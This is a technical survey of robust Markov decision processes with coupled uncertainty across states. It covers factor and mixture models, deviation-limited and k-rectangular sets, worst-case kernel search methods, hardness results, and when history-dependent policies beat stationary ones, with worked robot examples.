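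Coupled uncertainty in the rewards is much easier to handle when the transition kernel is known. The expected return is then a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy visits that state and action. Because this sum is linear in both the rewards and the visit frequencies, linear programming can find the policy with the best worst-case return over a finite list of reward functions, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* explains. If the kernel is uncertain, the visit frequencies also depend on which kernel the adversary chooses, and the problem is no longer linear.

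Rectangularity across states isn't always enough to make a problem tractable when both rewards and transitions are uncertain. Suppose the reward for a transition can depend on the next state, and the uncertainty set links these rewards to the transition probabilities within a single state. Grand-Clément's notes include a proof, which he credits ChatGPT with finding, that evaluating a policy can then be NP-hard even if the set is convex and s-rectangular.

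### Small problems and imperfect answers

A class of problems can be NP-hard even if some problems in it are easy to solve. The difficult cases in these proofs have many links, with a constraint for every vertex of a graph or a kernel for every clause of a formula. Correlated simulator errors, however, may come from only a few parameters. In the graph with four vertices, only λ was free, so trying different values of it was enough. Similarly, if friction is the only unknown, an engineer can evaluate a stationary policy at 1,000 friction values by solving 1,000 linear systems, and then make some allowance for the values in between.

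This approach soon becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. Sobanbabu and colleagues fitted 13 parameters to the Go2, and ten values for each would give ten trillion kernels. A compact description does not guarantee an easy problem either, since some models with shared factors are also NP-hard.

An engineer who can't find the best policy can still certify a good one if they can compute its worst-case return. This is easy for a finite list of kernels. For larger coupled sets it may be hard, and it then matters whether an approximation is too high or too low. An incomplete search can miss the worst kernel and overstate the guaranteed return. In the four-vertex graph, an engineer who tried only λ = 0 and λ = 1 would report 3.69, although the true worst case is 3.20. The rectangular extension gives 1, a valid but very loose lower bound. To improve on it, an algorithm for coupled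 sets has to prove a lower bound between 1 and 3.20. Finding bad kernels doesn't prove such a bound unless the algorithm also shows that no worse ones remain.

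## Is there a solvable middle ground?

A solvable middle ground exists only in part. Several models link the errors in different states and still allow dynamic programming, sometimes on an enlarged set of states. But the best known of them, the factor model, gives every stationary policy the same worst-case value as its rectangular extension under the usual kind of reward, so the link has no effect on the guarantee. Models that limit how often or in how many ways the kernel can deviate preserve some of the effect of a shared cause. However, they assume the robot can observe which transition probabilities applied at each earlier step, but it normally observes only which state it reached.

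### Building every row from a few factors

Goyal and Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Process* builds all the rows of the kernel from the same r probability distributions over next states, called *factors*. The row for state s and action a is

P(s, a) = Σ u_sa(i) wⁱ, over the factors i = 1, …, r.

The weights u_sa(i) are known and nonnegative, and they sum to 1 in each row. The factors wⁱ are uncertain. The formula describes a two-stage draw. Factor i is drawn with probability u_sa(i), and then the next state is drawn from wⁱ. If a factor changes, every row with positive weight on it changes too.

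Without a further condition, a factor model can represent any uncertainty set, including those that make the problem hard to solve, because a designer can give each row its own factor with weight 1. Goyal and Grand-Clément therefore assume that each factor comes from its own set Wⁱ and that the choice of one factor doesn't restrict the others. They call an uncertainty set that meets this condition *r-rectangular*. Such a set usually links the rows of different states, because those rows share factors.

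Value iteration for an r-rectangular set has two steps per round. The computer first finds the lowest average next-state value that each factor can have,

βᵢ = min over wⁱ in Wⁱ of Σ wⁱ(s′) v(s′),

and then updates every state:

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ u_sa(i) βᵢ ].

With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 12 factors, each round needs 12 minimizations instead of one for each of the 10,000 rows. There is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, which is not guaranteed for s-rectangular sets.

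The same model is called *d-rectangular* in problems with too many states for a table. In these problems, a learner often describes each state-action pair by d numbers, called features, and approximates values by weighted sums of them. A d-rectangular set uses the features as the weights u_sa(i). By the formula above, an action's value is its reward plus a weighted sum of the d numbers βᵢ, so the learner can estimate d numbers for each time step instead of a value for every state. Grand-Clément and colleagues point out that a d-rectangular set is exactly an r-rectangular set in a problem with a fixed number of steps.

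Factors can't represent every shared cause. In the crate example, pushing leads to the dock or to failure, and braking leads to the mark or to failure. If the two rows shared a factor that gave some probability to the dock, braking would sometimes send the crate back to the dock. Any factor they share must therefore always lead to failure, so it can't vary with friction.

### Tests on machines and patients

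Goyal and Grand-Clément tested the factor model on two small problems. One is a version of the machine-replacement problem with ten states and two actions. The other models a patient with five health states, death, and three drug doses. They fitted 12 factors to the nominal machine model and 8 to the nominal patient model, and let each entry of a factor change by at most τ. For comparison, they built an s-rectangular set in which each entry of a row could change by at most τ. The table gives worst-case values, scaled so that the nominal policy, the best one for the nominal model, returns 100 if that model is correct.

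| Problem | τ | Nominal policy, factor set | Nominal policy, s-rectangular set | Best policy, factor set | Best policy, s-rectangular set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.05 | 94.40 | 91.74 | 94.40 | 91.90 |
| Machine | 0.09 | 90.04 | 85.46 | 90.04 | 86.62 |
| Patient | 0.05 | 50.26 | 45.75 | 50.26 | 52.09 |
| Patient | 0.09 | 35.63 | 31.51 | 36.56 | 38.69 |

The nominal policy always has a higher worst-case value over the factor set than over the s-rectangular set. Goyal and Grand-Clément also ran the factor and s-rectangular robust policies on 10,000 random kernels near the nominal one. For the machine with τ = 0.09, the factor policy's average return was 99.9 when the random errors had a factor structure and 97.6 when every entry varied separately, compared with 97.7 and 95.8 for the s-rectangular policy. For the patient, the factor policy averaged 91.3 and 73.8, compared with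 87.3 and 64.9 for the s-rectangular policy. They concluded that the factor set is a less conservative model of uncertainty.

The results are mixed. In the machine problem, the factor policy was identical to the nominal policy, so its higher averages show only that a policy with no added caution does better outside the worst case. In the patient problem, the best policy's guarantee is higher over the s-rectangular set than over the factor set. This couldn't happen if the factor set were a subset of the s-rectangular set, so the two sets differ in more than the links between states.

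### The same worst case without the links

Suppose two states, X and Y, each lead to either a good state G or a bad state B. Factor 1 leads to G with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and factor 2 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.5. X gives the factors weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and Y gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The probability of reaching G is then between 0.57 and 0.77 from X and between 0.36 and 0.56 from Y.

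The probability for X can be 0.57 only if both factors are at their lowest, and then the probability for Y must be 0.36. The rectangular extension also allows 0.57 for X with 0.56 for Y, but this combination doesn't help the adversary. As in the earlier case of one shared probability, the adversary minimizes the robot's chance of reaching G from both states by setting both factors to their lowest values.

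The argument works for any number of states and factors. The weights are never negative, so lowering a factor's average next-state value can't raise the value of any row. The kernel built from the r worst factors is therefore the worst one for every state and action at once, which is the condition under which an extension is exact. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that if the reward depends only on the current state and action, every stationary policy has the same worst-case value over a compact r-rectangular set as over its sa-rectangular extension. Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows that the same deterministic stationary policies are optimal for both sets from every starting state.

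The notes give a second explanation, which treats each factor, or shared cause, as an extra state. The robot goes from state s to factor i with the known probability u_sa(i), and from there to the next state with the uncertain probabilities wⁱ. Each factor now has its own row, and the adversary can choose these rows independently, so the enlarged problem is sa-rectangular. Each original step now takes two steps, so the discount factor becomes √γ.

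Grand-Clément and colleagues extend the result to two larger families of sets. In the first, the weights are also uncertain, but the adversary must choose them separately for each state. In the second, some states use factors and the others use an s-rectangular set. In both cases, the s-rectangular extension gives the same worst-case values as the original set.

A constraint that links the factors can take a set outside these families. But the separate minimizations in value iteration may then pick factors that can't occur together, and so fail to give the worst case. The model is easy to solve because the factors are independent, but their independence also makes the links irrelevant. Goyal and Grand-Clément left open what happens when a small, fixed number of factors depend on each other.

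### Where did the reported gains come from?

Both test problems in Goyal and Grand-Clément have rewards that depend only on the state and action, so the equivalence applies to them. If Goyal and Grand-Clément had removed every link between states from their factor sets, they would have obtained the same worst-case values and could have chosen the same policies. The gains in the table must therefore come from differences in the rows that each set allows, not from the coupling.

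One difference is the budget for total change. In the factor set, the L1 distance of each factor from its nominal value is at most √S·τ, where S is the number of states. A row is a weighted average of factors, so it can't move farther than that. In the s-rectangular set, the rows for all A actions in a state share a budget of √(SA)·τ, and the adversary can use all of it on one row. That row can then move up to √A times as far as the factor set's bound allows, which is 41 percent farther for the machine and 73 percent farther for the patient. The nominal policy always takes the same action in a given state, so the adversary has no reason to use the budget on any other row.

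The cap on individual entries can shrink the factor rows further. Suppose a row leads to one state with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. If the adversary changes the row directly, it can take up to τ from each entry, or 2τ in total if the budget allows. But if the row is a mixture of two factors that each lead to one state with certainty, each factor can lose at most τ, so their weighted average also loses at most τ.

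The shared budget probably also explains why the s-rectangular set has the higher guarantee for the best patient policy. A shared budget lets the doctor hedge by choosing doses at random, which doesn't improve the guarantee with a factor set.

Smaller uncertainty sets for the rows can be an advantage if the data support them. Twelve factors have fewer unknown numbers than twenty rows, and data from one state can help estimate a factor that matters in another. But in these experiments, Goyal and Grand-Clément set τ by hand and used the same value for factors and rows. The tests therefore don't measure how much smaller the row sets would be if both kinds of set were estimated from the same data at the same confidence level.

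### Rewards that depend on the next state

The equivalence can fail if the reward for a transition depends on both the state the robot leaves and the state it reaches. The links then matter, but *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with a single factor. ChatGPT found the proof, which starts from the Clique problem of deciding whether a graph contains at least a given number of vertices that are all joined to each other.

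With one factor, every row is the same distribution p. The robot starts outside the graph and at every step jumps to a vertex drawn from p, regardless of where it is. The first jump earns nothing. Each later jump earns 0 if an edge joins the old and new vertices and 1 otherwise, so staying at the same vertex earns 1. With a discount factor of ½, the expected return equals the probability that two successive draws are not joined by an edge.

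The adversary wants successive vertices to be joined. If it spreads p evenly over a clique of k vertices, two draws fail to be joined only when they are the same vertex, which has probability 1/k. A theorem by Motzkin and Straus implies that no choice of p does better than an even spread over the largest clique. The worst-case value is therefore 1/k, where k is the size of the largest clique, so an algorithm that could quickly decide whether this value is at most some number could also quickly solve the Clique problem.

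For example, suppose that A, B and C are all joined to each other and D is joined only to C. The largest clique has three vertices, so the worst-case value is 1/3. In the rectangular extension, the adversary can use a different distribution at each vertex. It sends the robot back and forth between A and B forever, which gives a value of 0. The value is 0 for any graph with at least one edge, so it gives no information about the size of the largest clique.

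Next-state rewards can also make memory useful. In another example from the notes, the robot moves between two states, and wherever it is now, its next state is the first one with the same unknown probability p. One action is better if the robot stays and the other if it leaves. With γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy guarantees −3.33. A policy that records the state reached on the first move, and from then on chooses actions as if p favors that state, guarantees −2.66.

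A reward that depends on the next state does not cause this problem if it is the sum of one part for the state and action and another part for the next state. The second part adds to the value of the next state, whatever the previous state was, so the same factors are still worst for every row. A walking robot's reward for progress has this form, because it is the new position minus the old one. A penalty on the squared change in speed does not, because expanding the square gives a product of the old and new speeds.

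Including the previous state in the current one would turn any reward that depends on the next state into an ordinary reward. But rows from different states would then lead to different next states, so they could no longer share factors.

### Mixing known models

Liu and Xu's *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* reverses the roles of weights and distributions. The designer knows the d models φ₁, …, φ_d but not their weights θᵢ:

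P(s, a) = Σ θᵢ φᵢ(s, a).

This fits the warehouse floor exactly. Let φ₁ be the model of the slickest floor and φ₂ the model of the grippiest. If φ₁ has weight θ, pushing succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.3θ and braking with probability 0.9 − 0.3θ. A single θ determines both rows, which trace the friction line as θ goes from 0 to 1.

But Liu and Xu let θ differ between rows. They allow all weights within some distance of the nominal weights and define the uncertainty set as a Cartesian product over states and actions, which makes it sa-rectangular. The set therefore doesn't model a shared shift in the parameter. The adversary can choose θ = 0 for pushing and θ = 1 for braking, so the worst-case value of pushing is again 0.32 instead of 0.49. Liu and Xu also let the weights differ between time steps. That alone would give 0.32 here, because the robot pushes at the first step and brakes at the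 second.

The set's advantage again comes from the shape of its rows. One of Liu and Xu's examples has three next states and two known models with equal weights. If each weight can change by up to 1/8, the row can move only along a short line segment. The smallest ordinary ball that covers this segment has a radius of 0.1 in total variation (half the L1 distance), and it also contains rows that no mixture of the two models can produce.

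Liu and Xu also study how much data a learner needs. The learner has K recorded trajectories of H steps from the nominal environment, and its shortfall is the gap between its policy's worst-case value and the best possible one. For total variation, the shortfall is at most of the order dH²C/√K, ignoring logarithms, where C describes how well the data cover the problem. Quadrupling the number of trajectories therefore halves the bound, which doesn't depend on the number of states. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the bound also contains a factor that can grow exponentially with H. The algorithm behind these bounds includes planning steps that are too hard to compute, so Liu and Xu also provide two practical versions that estimate them. The data don't help to choose the radius, because they come from the nominal environment and not from the one where the policy will run.

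Requiring one θ for all the rows would model the floor correctly but would make the general problem hard again. The Clique example is already a mixture of this kind, in which model i sends the robot to vertex i from everywhere and has weight θᵢ. Here the designer can record the previous vertex in the state, because the enlarged rows can still share the same weights. Policy evaluation with shared weights is therefore NP-hard even if the reward depends only on the current state. The proof needs as many models as the graph has vertices, so it doesn't rule out fast methods for two or three models.

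### Lightning does not strike twice

Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed a different kind of limit, which they called "lightning does not strike twice". The adversary can replace the nominal row with a worse one from a rectangular set, but at most k times in a run. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* explains how to solve this model by adding the number of deviations so far to the state. If j deviations have occurred and j is less than k, the value of state s is

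v(s, j) = max over a of min{ N(s, a, j), D(s, a, j + 1) }.

N(s, a, j) is the expected reward plus discounted next value under the nominal row, with the count left at j. D(s, a, j + 1) is the lowest such sum over the alternative rows, with the count raised by one. Once the count reaches k, only N applies. The computation needs k + 1 copies of each state, so a limit of three deviations turns 1,000 states into 4,000.

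In the crate example, the nominal probabilities are both 0.75, and the adversary can lower either to 0.6. Pushing is worth 0.51 if no deviations are allowed. With one deviation, it is worth about 0.41, because the adversary can lower the probability for the push or the stop but not both. With two, it is worth 0.32, the same as under the rectangular set.

A limit like this suits rare, separate accidents but is a poor model of a wrong parameter, because it counts how often the kernel deviates and not by how much. If the friction coefficient is off by one percent, almost every contact with the floor is a deviation. On a floor where slickness makes both pushing and braking worse, the true return can be as low as 0.32, below the 0.41 guaranteed for k = 1. The certificate is still valid, because the true kernel deviates twice and so lies outside the set, but an engineer who expected k = 1 to cover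 a slick floor would be wrong.

The policy also depends on j, so the robot has to know how many deviations have already happened. Reaching a state that is impossible under the nominal row would prove a deviation. Otherwise the evidence is usually weak. A jam has probability 0.25 under the nominal row and 0.4 under the worst one, so seeing a jam multiplies the odds of a deviation by only 1.6. The model is more realistic when accidents are visible, as when a conveyor reports a fault.

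This assumption matters for choosing a policy but not for evaluating a stationary one. If the robot ignores j, the computer can still track j for the adversary and find the worst case. An engineer can therefore certify a stationary policy against k deviations even if the robot can't detect any of them.

### When the robot can see the past

*k-rectangular* sets, also due to Mannor, Mebel and Xu, generalize this idea for problems in which the robot visits each state at most once. After each step, the robot learns all the transition probabilities that applied in the state it just left. This can rule out some kernels and narrow the possibilities for the states ahead. A set is k-rectangular if, for any group of states still ahead, at most k different sets of possibilities can remain, whatever the robot has learned. The computer adds the current set of possibilities to the state and then uses dynamic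 programming.

This can model a shared parameter, such as whether the floor is slick, medium or grippy. Before the first push, all three are possible. The push reveals the success probability, which identifies the floor, so only one remains possible at the dock. Dynamic programming then finds the correct worst-case value of pushing, 0.49, which ordinary robust value iteration can't find.

However, the robot learns from one push only whether it succeeded, not the probability of success. In the crate example this makes no difference, because the robot has no choice at the dock. But suppose it had two ways to brake, one that succeeds with probability 0.9 on a slick floor and 0.6 on a grippy one, and another with these probabilities reversed. A robot that knows which floor it is on can always stop the crate with probability 0.9, but one that doesn't can guarantee only 0.75, by tossing a coin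 to choose how to brake. The calculated guarantee can therefore be too high if the robot can't measure friction, whereas breaking the links between states can only make a guarantee too low.

The k-rectangular model can also be too pessimistic, because the adversary commits to a kernel only as the run unfolds. In the earlier example, a fair coin starts the robot in state X, where it succeeds with probability p, or in state Y, where it succeeds with probability 1 − p. If p must be 0 or 1, the true worst-case success probability is one half. In the k-rectangular model, however, the adversary picks p after the coin lands, choosing 0 in X and 1 in Y, so the robot always fails. The value of p is consistent within each run but differs between the two. The model therefore preserves links between states that the robot visits in the same run, but not between states that it can reach only in different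 runs.

The number of possibilities also has to be small. A continuous range of friction values contains infinitely many, so the engineer has to choose a few representative values. This is manageable for one parameter, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If each observation rules out only some of the combinations, the number of possible sets of remaining combinations is even larger.

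## What can algorithms for coupled sets deliver?

Published algorithms can search a coupled set for bad kernels and improve a policy against the ones they find. Researchers have tried them on problems with up to 128 states. Their guarantees are weaker than those of robust value iteration. The method that provably finds the worst kernel in a general convex set can need exponentially many steps, and no surviving proof shows that gradient methods find the best policy for coupled sets in general. Against a fixed but unknown kernel, a robot that uses memory to learn as it acts can sometimes guarantee more than any stationary policy.

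### Searching for the worst kernel

In the earlier delivery example, the two opposed legs succeed with probabilities p and 1 − p. If p is between 0.3 and 0.6, the chance of completing both legs is 0.21 at p = 0.3, rises to 0.25 at p = 0.5 and falls to 0.24 at p = 0.6. An algorithm that starts at p = 0.55 and keeps moving p in the direction that lowers this chance will stop at p = 0.6 and return 0.24, but the true worst case is 0.21, at p = 0.3.

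Li and colleagues propose two search methods for sets in which the kernel is a linear function of q unknown parameters that lie in a convex region. Both methods use the gradient, the rate at which the policy's return changes with each parameter. They compute it by weighting the change in each transition probability by how often the policy uses that row of the kernel and how much the next state is worth.

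One method, projected Langevin dynamics, adds random noise to every gradient step and moves the parameters back into the region whenever they leave it. In the delivery example, the noise can carry p over the hump at 0.5. Li and colleagues prove that, for any ε, the expected gap to the true worst case is at most ε after enough steps. Their bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with a power of q. It also depends on constants that the theorem doesn't specify, so an engineer can't use it to decide when to stop.

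The other method, conservative policy iteration, has no noise. At each iteration it replaces the return with a linear approximation around the current kernel, finds the kernel in the set that minimizes it, and moves part of the way toward that kernel. If the cost per time step is between 0 and 1, the method stops within 8γ²/(ε²(1 − γ)⁵) iterations, which is about 65 million for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the problem. But the method can stop at a local worst case, as it would at p = 0.6.

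Li and colleagues bound the resulting error using a measure of non-rectangularity, δ, which is how much further the adversary could lower the linear approximation if it could use the whole s-rectangular extension. For an s-rectangular set, δ is zero. The error is at most D(2ε + δ), where D is the largest ratio between how often the policy visits the same state under any two kernels in the extension. The theorem assumes that the robot can eventually get from any state to any other under every kernel in the extension.

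The delivery example doesn't meet this assumption, but the calculation still shows what the bound can guarantee. At p = 0.6, the extension lets the first leg's probability fall to 0.3 while the second leg's stays at 0.4. This lowers the approximation by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, while no change within the coupled set lowers it, so δ is 0.12. Even if D is 1, its smallest possible value, the engineer can conclude only that the worst case is at least 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12. The rectangular extension gives the same number, 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

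This agreement follows from the proof, which bounds the distance from the kernel found to the worst kernel in the extension, not just to the worst one in the coupled set. The theorem's lower bound on the return is therefore never higher than the one from robust value iteration. A small δ shows that the search has come close to the worst case, but also means that the coupling hardly matters near that kernel.

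In their main test on coupled sets, Li and colleagues evaluated a random policy on a grid with 25 cells and four actions, using an ellipsoid in 2,400 parameters as the uncertainty set. For small ellipsoids, the noisy search found kernels that were worse for the policy than those the deterministic search found. For large ellipsoids, the results matched. On grids with four cells, the difference between the two searches reached 80 percent. The noisy search took about five to seven minutes, and the deterministic search took about eight to thirty-three. But the noisy search ran for only 100 steps, far too few for a guarantee that requires exponentially many steps in the number of parameters. The test therefore shows that the deterministic search missed some bad kernels, but not that the noisy search found the worst ones. A larger test, with 400 states, used an s-rectangular set.

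### A bound on the safe side

Both searches report the return under a kernel that they have found, so an incomplete search overstates the guarantee. An older method by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, which Li and colleagues use for comparison, approximates the policy's value in each state by a linear function of the unknown parameters ξ. Such a function can provide a valid lower bound. Suppose that the functions w satisfy

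w(s, ξ) ≤ r(s) + γ Σ P_ξ(s, s′) w(s′, ξ)

for every state s and every ξ in the region, where r and P_ξ are the rewards and transition probabilities under the policy. Substituting the inequality into itself repeatedly shows that w(s, ξ) is never above the true value of s. The lowest w at the starting state is then a lower bound on the worst-case return.

If w can't vary with ξ, the best bound of this kind is the worst-case value over the s-rectangular extension. Letting w be linear in ξ can't make the bound worse, because linear functions include constant ones. In the delivery example, the second leg's value is exactly 1 − p, which is linear, so w can equal it. The first leg's w must then be at most p(1 − p), and the constant 0.21 satisfies this for every p in the range. The resulting bound, 0.21, is the exact worst case. With constants alone, the second leg's w could be at most 0.4, and the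 bound would be 0.12 again.

The inequalities are quadratic in ξ, and when the region is an ellipsoid, convex optimization can enforce them at every point at once. However, a policy's value is usually a curved function of the parameters, and Li and colleagues note that the linear approximation is accurate only for small uncertainty sets. When the approximation is inaccurate, the bound is too low but still valid.

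On the ten-state machine-replacement problem, Li and colleagues compared this method with their own method for improving policies. With five unknown parameters, the true costs of the two methods' policies differed by at most 0.5 percent. Their method was slightly better only with the shortest records of past transitions, which give the largest uncertainty sets.

### One budget for the whole kernel

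Some coupled sets have a shape that makes policy evaluation easier. In *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) study the set of all kernels within distance β of the nominal model, measured by a single norm over all the rows. They point out that the usual hardness proof needs a set with many linear constraints, and this set has only one constraint, the budget β. The proof therefore doesn't apply to this set, but that alone doesn't provide an algorithm.

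Their algorithm starts by dividing the set. Once the adversary has decided how much of the budget to spend on each row, the remaining problem is sa-rectangular. The coupled set is therefore a union of infinitely many sa-rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the budget. In each of them, the worst kernel has a simple form,

P(s, a) = P̂(s, a) − b(s, a) k,

where P̂ is the nominal kernel, b(s, a) is the amount spent on that row, and k is a pattern of changes that sums to zero. The adversary takes probability from the same good states and gives it to the same bad states in every row, and only the amount varies.

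This form leads to an explicit formula for the loss of return:

γ (Σ d(s) b(s)) ⟨k, v⟩ / (1 + γ⟨k, v_b⟩).

Here d(s) is the discounted number of visits to state s, b(s) is the average of b(s, a) over the policy's actions, and v holds the state values. The vector v_b holds the state values when b is the reward, and angle brackets denote a sum of products over states. The visits and values all come from the nominal model. The adversary gains by using its budget in states the robot visits often and by steering the robot toward low-value states.

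Maximizing the resulting return over policies gives what Kumar and colleagues call the dual form of the robust problem. In an ordinary MDP, the dual is a linear program over the possible visit frequencies. In the robust problem, the corresponding set doesn't appear to be convex, judging by ten million samples from a case with three states and two actions, so the dual doesn't make the best policy easy to find.

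For a fixed policy, the computer finds the largest loss by bisection. At each step, it checks whether the adversary can cause a loss greater than λ, the midpoint of the current interval, and keeps the half that contains the largest loss. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 10, so ten checks determine it to within about 0.01.

How hard each check is depends on the norm. For the L1 norm, with k fixed, the loss is a ratio of two linear functions of b, so it is largest when the whole budget goes to one row, and the computer can try the rows one at a time. Wang and Si describe the polynomial-time result as applying to the L1 case. For the L2 norm, the computer has to find the nonnegative vector b that a certain matrix stretches most. This problem is NP-hard for general matrices, though it would be a standard eigenvector calculation if b could have negative entries. Kumar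 and colleagues compute the eigenvectors, drop their negative entries and keep the best candidate. Each check then takes on the order of S³A³ operations.

This shortcut can miss the adversary's best choice and so overstate the guarantee. In tests with eight actions and up to 128 states, it found kernels far more damaging than those random sampling found in the same time. A general-purpose optimizer sometimes got stuck at poor solutions but did slightly more damage on average, so the shortcut doesn't always find the worst kernel.

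The set also has two limitations as a model of simulator error. First, the radius must be small enough that no kernel in the set has a negative probability, which is impossible if the nominal model rules out any transition. The crate problem rules out most transitions. Second, like other budgets for total error, this one is a poor model of errors that share a cause. If a wrong friction value shifts each of 100 rows by an L2 distance of 0.02, the total distance is √100 × 0.02 = 0.2. A ball large enough to contain this kernel also lets the adversary shift a single row by 0.2.

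### Physical parameters in continuous time

A set defined by physical parameters avoids this problem because the same values apply everywhere. Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026), in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe the system by a differential equation,

dx/dt = f(t, x, u) + g_ξ(t, x, u),

where x is the state, u is the control, f is the nominal model and g_ξ is an error that depends on the parameters ξ. For a sliding crate, ξ could be its mass and its friction coefficient. The adversary chooses one ξ from a compact set for the entire run.

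The main algorithm has two loops. The inner loop adjusts ξ to raise the cost of the current policy, and the outer loop adjusts the policy to lower the cost under the ξ that the inner loop found. Both loops need gradients, and one way to get them is to simulate a run and then solve a second equation backward in time. The solution shows how a small change in the state at each moment would affect the total cost, and a single backward pass gives the effect of every parameter on that cost.

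With exact gradients, the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. With gradients estimated from samples, the number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/ε. But both rates assume gradient dominance for the policy and, separately, for the adversary. The delivery example violates the adversary's condition, because no small change from p = 0.6 makes things worse, yet 0.6 is not the worst value. Veeravalli and colleagues say that the condition may require rectangularity. They also propose an optimizer that moves a population of candidate parameters with added noise, but its guarantee requires a further stability assumption.

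They tested both optimizers on linear-quadratic control, a standard problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, using neural networks to represent the dynamics and the uncertainty set. The continuous-time methods achieved better robust performance than the discrete-time ones. This result supports how the continuous-time methods compute gradients but doesn't show that the inner loop finds the worst parameters.

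### Which convergence claims survive?

Kitamura and colleagues' refutation concerns the search for a policy, not the search for a kernel. Li and colleagues' two evaluation theorems and Kumar and colleagues' bisection don't use gradient dominance for the policy, so all three still hold under their own assumptions.

Li and colleagues also claimed that alternating between evaluation and policy steps finds an ε-optimal policy in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴, but this claim no longer has a valid proof. They argue that the method reaches a policy at which some weighted average of the slopes under the tied worst kernels is small, and then wrongly infer that the slope under one of those kernels is small. Kitamura and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in their own 2025 proof. Ties can occur even when the set is convex. If p could range from 0.3 to 0.7 in the delivery example, both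 ends would be equally bad. The counterexample uses a list of two kernels, so it doesn't show that the method fails on an ellipsoid. The method is still proven to approach policies that small changes can't improve much.

Kumar and colleagues claim that their policy search needs on the order of 1/ε⁸ steps. They get this number by adding up the bisection steps over the 1/ε⁴ policy updates in the theorem by Wang, Ho and Petrik, so their claim fails along with that theorem. Veeravalli and colleagues assume gradient dominance instead of deriving it, so their rates are consistent with the refutation but don't apply to problems without gradient dominance.

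The argument would hold again if every policy had a unique worst kernel, but Yan Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that for a finite list of kernels, only trivial problems meet this condition. Any policy can change gradually into any other, and if the two policies had different worst kernels, two kernels would have to tie for worst somewhere in between. Uniqueness therefore means that the same kernel is worst for every policy, so the robust problem is an ordinary MDP. For other coupled sets, the condition can hold in less trivial ways, but Yan Li expects it to be hard to verify.

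An engineer can still run gradient methods from several starting points, keep the best policy found, and certify it with a lower bound from linear value functions.

### When memory helps

All the methods so far look for stationary policies. Yan Li's hardness proof includes a problem in which this restriction is very costly. A robot makes a series of left-or-right decisions with different stakes, such as 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Under one kernel, going left costs the stake and going right is free. Under the other, it is the reverse. For any stationary policy, the expected costs under the two kernels add up to 10, so the worst-case cost is at least 5. Finding the best deterministic policy means dividing the stakes as evenly as possible, which is NP-hard for long lists. (A modified version of the problem covers policies that toss coins.)

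The problem is easy for a robot with memory. It tosses a coin to make the first decision, and whether that decision incurs a cost reveals the kernel. The robot then avoids every later cost, so its expected cost is 1.5 under either kernel.

Memory can also help when the set is convex. Suppose a robot gives a crate a test push, which succeeds with an unknown probability p between 0 and 1, and then goes to the dock whatever the result. There it must choose one of two brakes and use it for both attempts to stop the crate. Brake A works with probability p at each attempt and brake B with probability 1 − p. A stationary policy can't use the result of the test, because the robot is in the same state at the dock either way. The best such a policy can do is choose a brake by tossing a fair coin, which guarantees a success probability of only 0.5, because brake A never works if p is 0 and brake B never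 works if p is 1.

A robot with memory can choose brake A after a successful test and brake B after a failed one. It then stops the crate with probability 1 − p + p², which is never below 0.75. At p = 0 and p = 1, where a wrong choice would be disastrous, the test always identifies the right brake. At p = ½ the test is uninformative, but either brake works with probability 0.75.

No policy can guarantee more than this. Even a robot that knew p could succeed with a probability of only 0.75 at p = ½. In general, the guarantee of any policy is at most

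min over P in U of max over π of R(π, P),

the return of a fully informed robot under the kernel that is worst for it. Memory can help only if the best stationary policy falls short of this ceiling.

For a compact convex s-rectangular set, no policy has a higher guarantee than the best stationary policy, because the set contains a kernel under which even a robot that knows the kernel can't beat the stationary guarantee. In the s-rectangular extension of the brake example, the adversary can make both brakes fail regardless of the test push, so every policy guarantees 0. A rectangular model therefore leaves out both the link between the errors and the benefit of learning.

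In the earlier two-state example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, remembering one observation raised the guarantee from −3.33 to −2.66, cutting the loss by a fifth. The best policy may need to remember much more. Yan Li notes that the space needed to store a history-dependent policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

These gains also require the kernel to stay fixed. If the floor could change between the test push and the braking, the test result could be misleading, and the policy that relies on it would have no guarantee.

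### Learning as a robust policy

Given enough time, a robot can learn any fixed kernel well enough to act almost optimally, if its mistakes are reversible. Wang and Si use this to find robust policies for coupled sets without dynamic programming. They score a policy by its long-run average reward per step instead of its discounted return. Let α(P) be the best average a robot could achieve if it knew the kernel P. The policy's *regret* after T steps is T·α(P) minus its expected total reward.

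Wang and Si prove that a policy is robust-optimal if its regret grows more slowly than T, uniformly over the uncertainty set. The regret divided by T is the policy's average shortfall, which then goes to zero under every kernel. The policy therefore guarantees the infimum of α(P) over the set, which is the most any policy can guarantee in the average-reward problem. The set doesn't have to be rectangular or even convex.

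Existing learning algorithms meet this condition if every kernel in the set is *weakly communicating*, meaning that the robot can get from any state to any other by some policy, except for states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does. Weak communication rules out irreversible mistakes. If one wrong action could break the robot permanently, the robot might have no safe way to learn which action was wrong, and Wang and Si construct a set for which every policy has regret proportional to T.

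A standard learner doesn't need to know the uncertainty set or do the hard search for its worst kernel. But the engineer still has to search the set to find the minimum of α(P), which is needed to state what the policy guarantees.

The average also does not reflect early losses. The regret of typical learning algorithms grows roughly as √T. If the regret is 3√T, the robot loses 300 units of reward in the first 10,000 steps and 3,000 in the first million, although its average loss per step falls from 0.03 to 0.003. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards after the first 50 steps carry about half a percent of the total weight, so a learner that needs thousands of steps may have a poor discounted guarantee.

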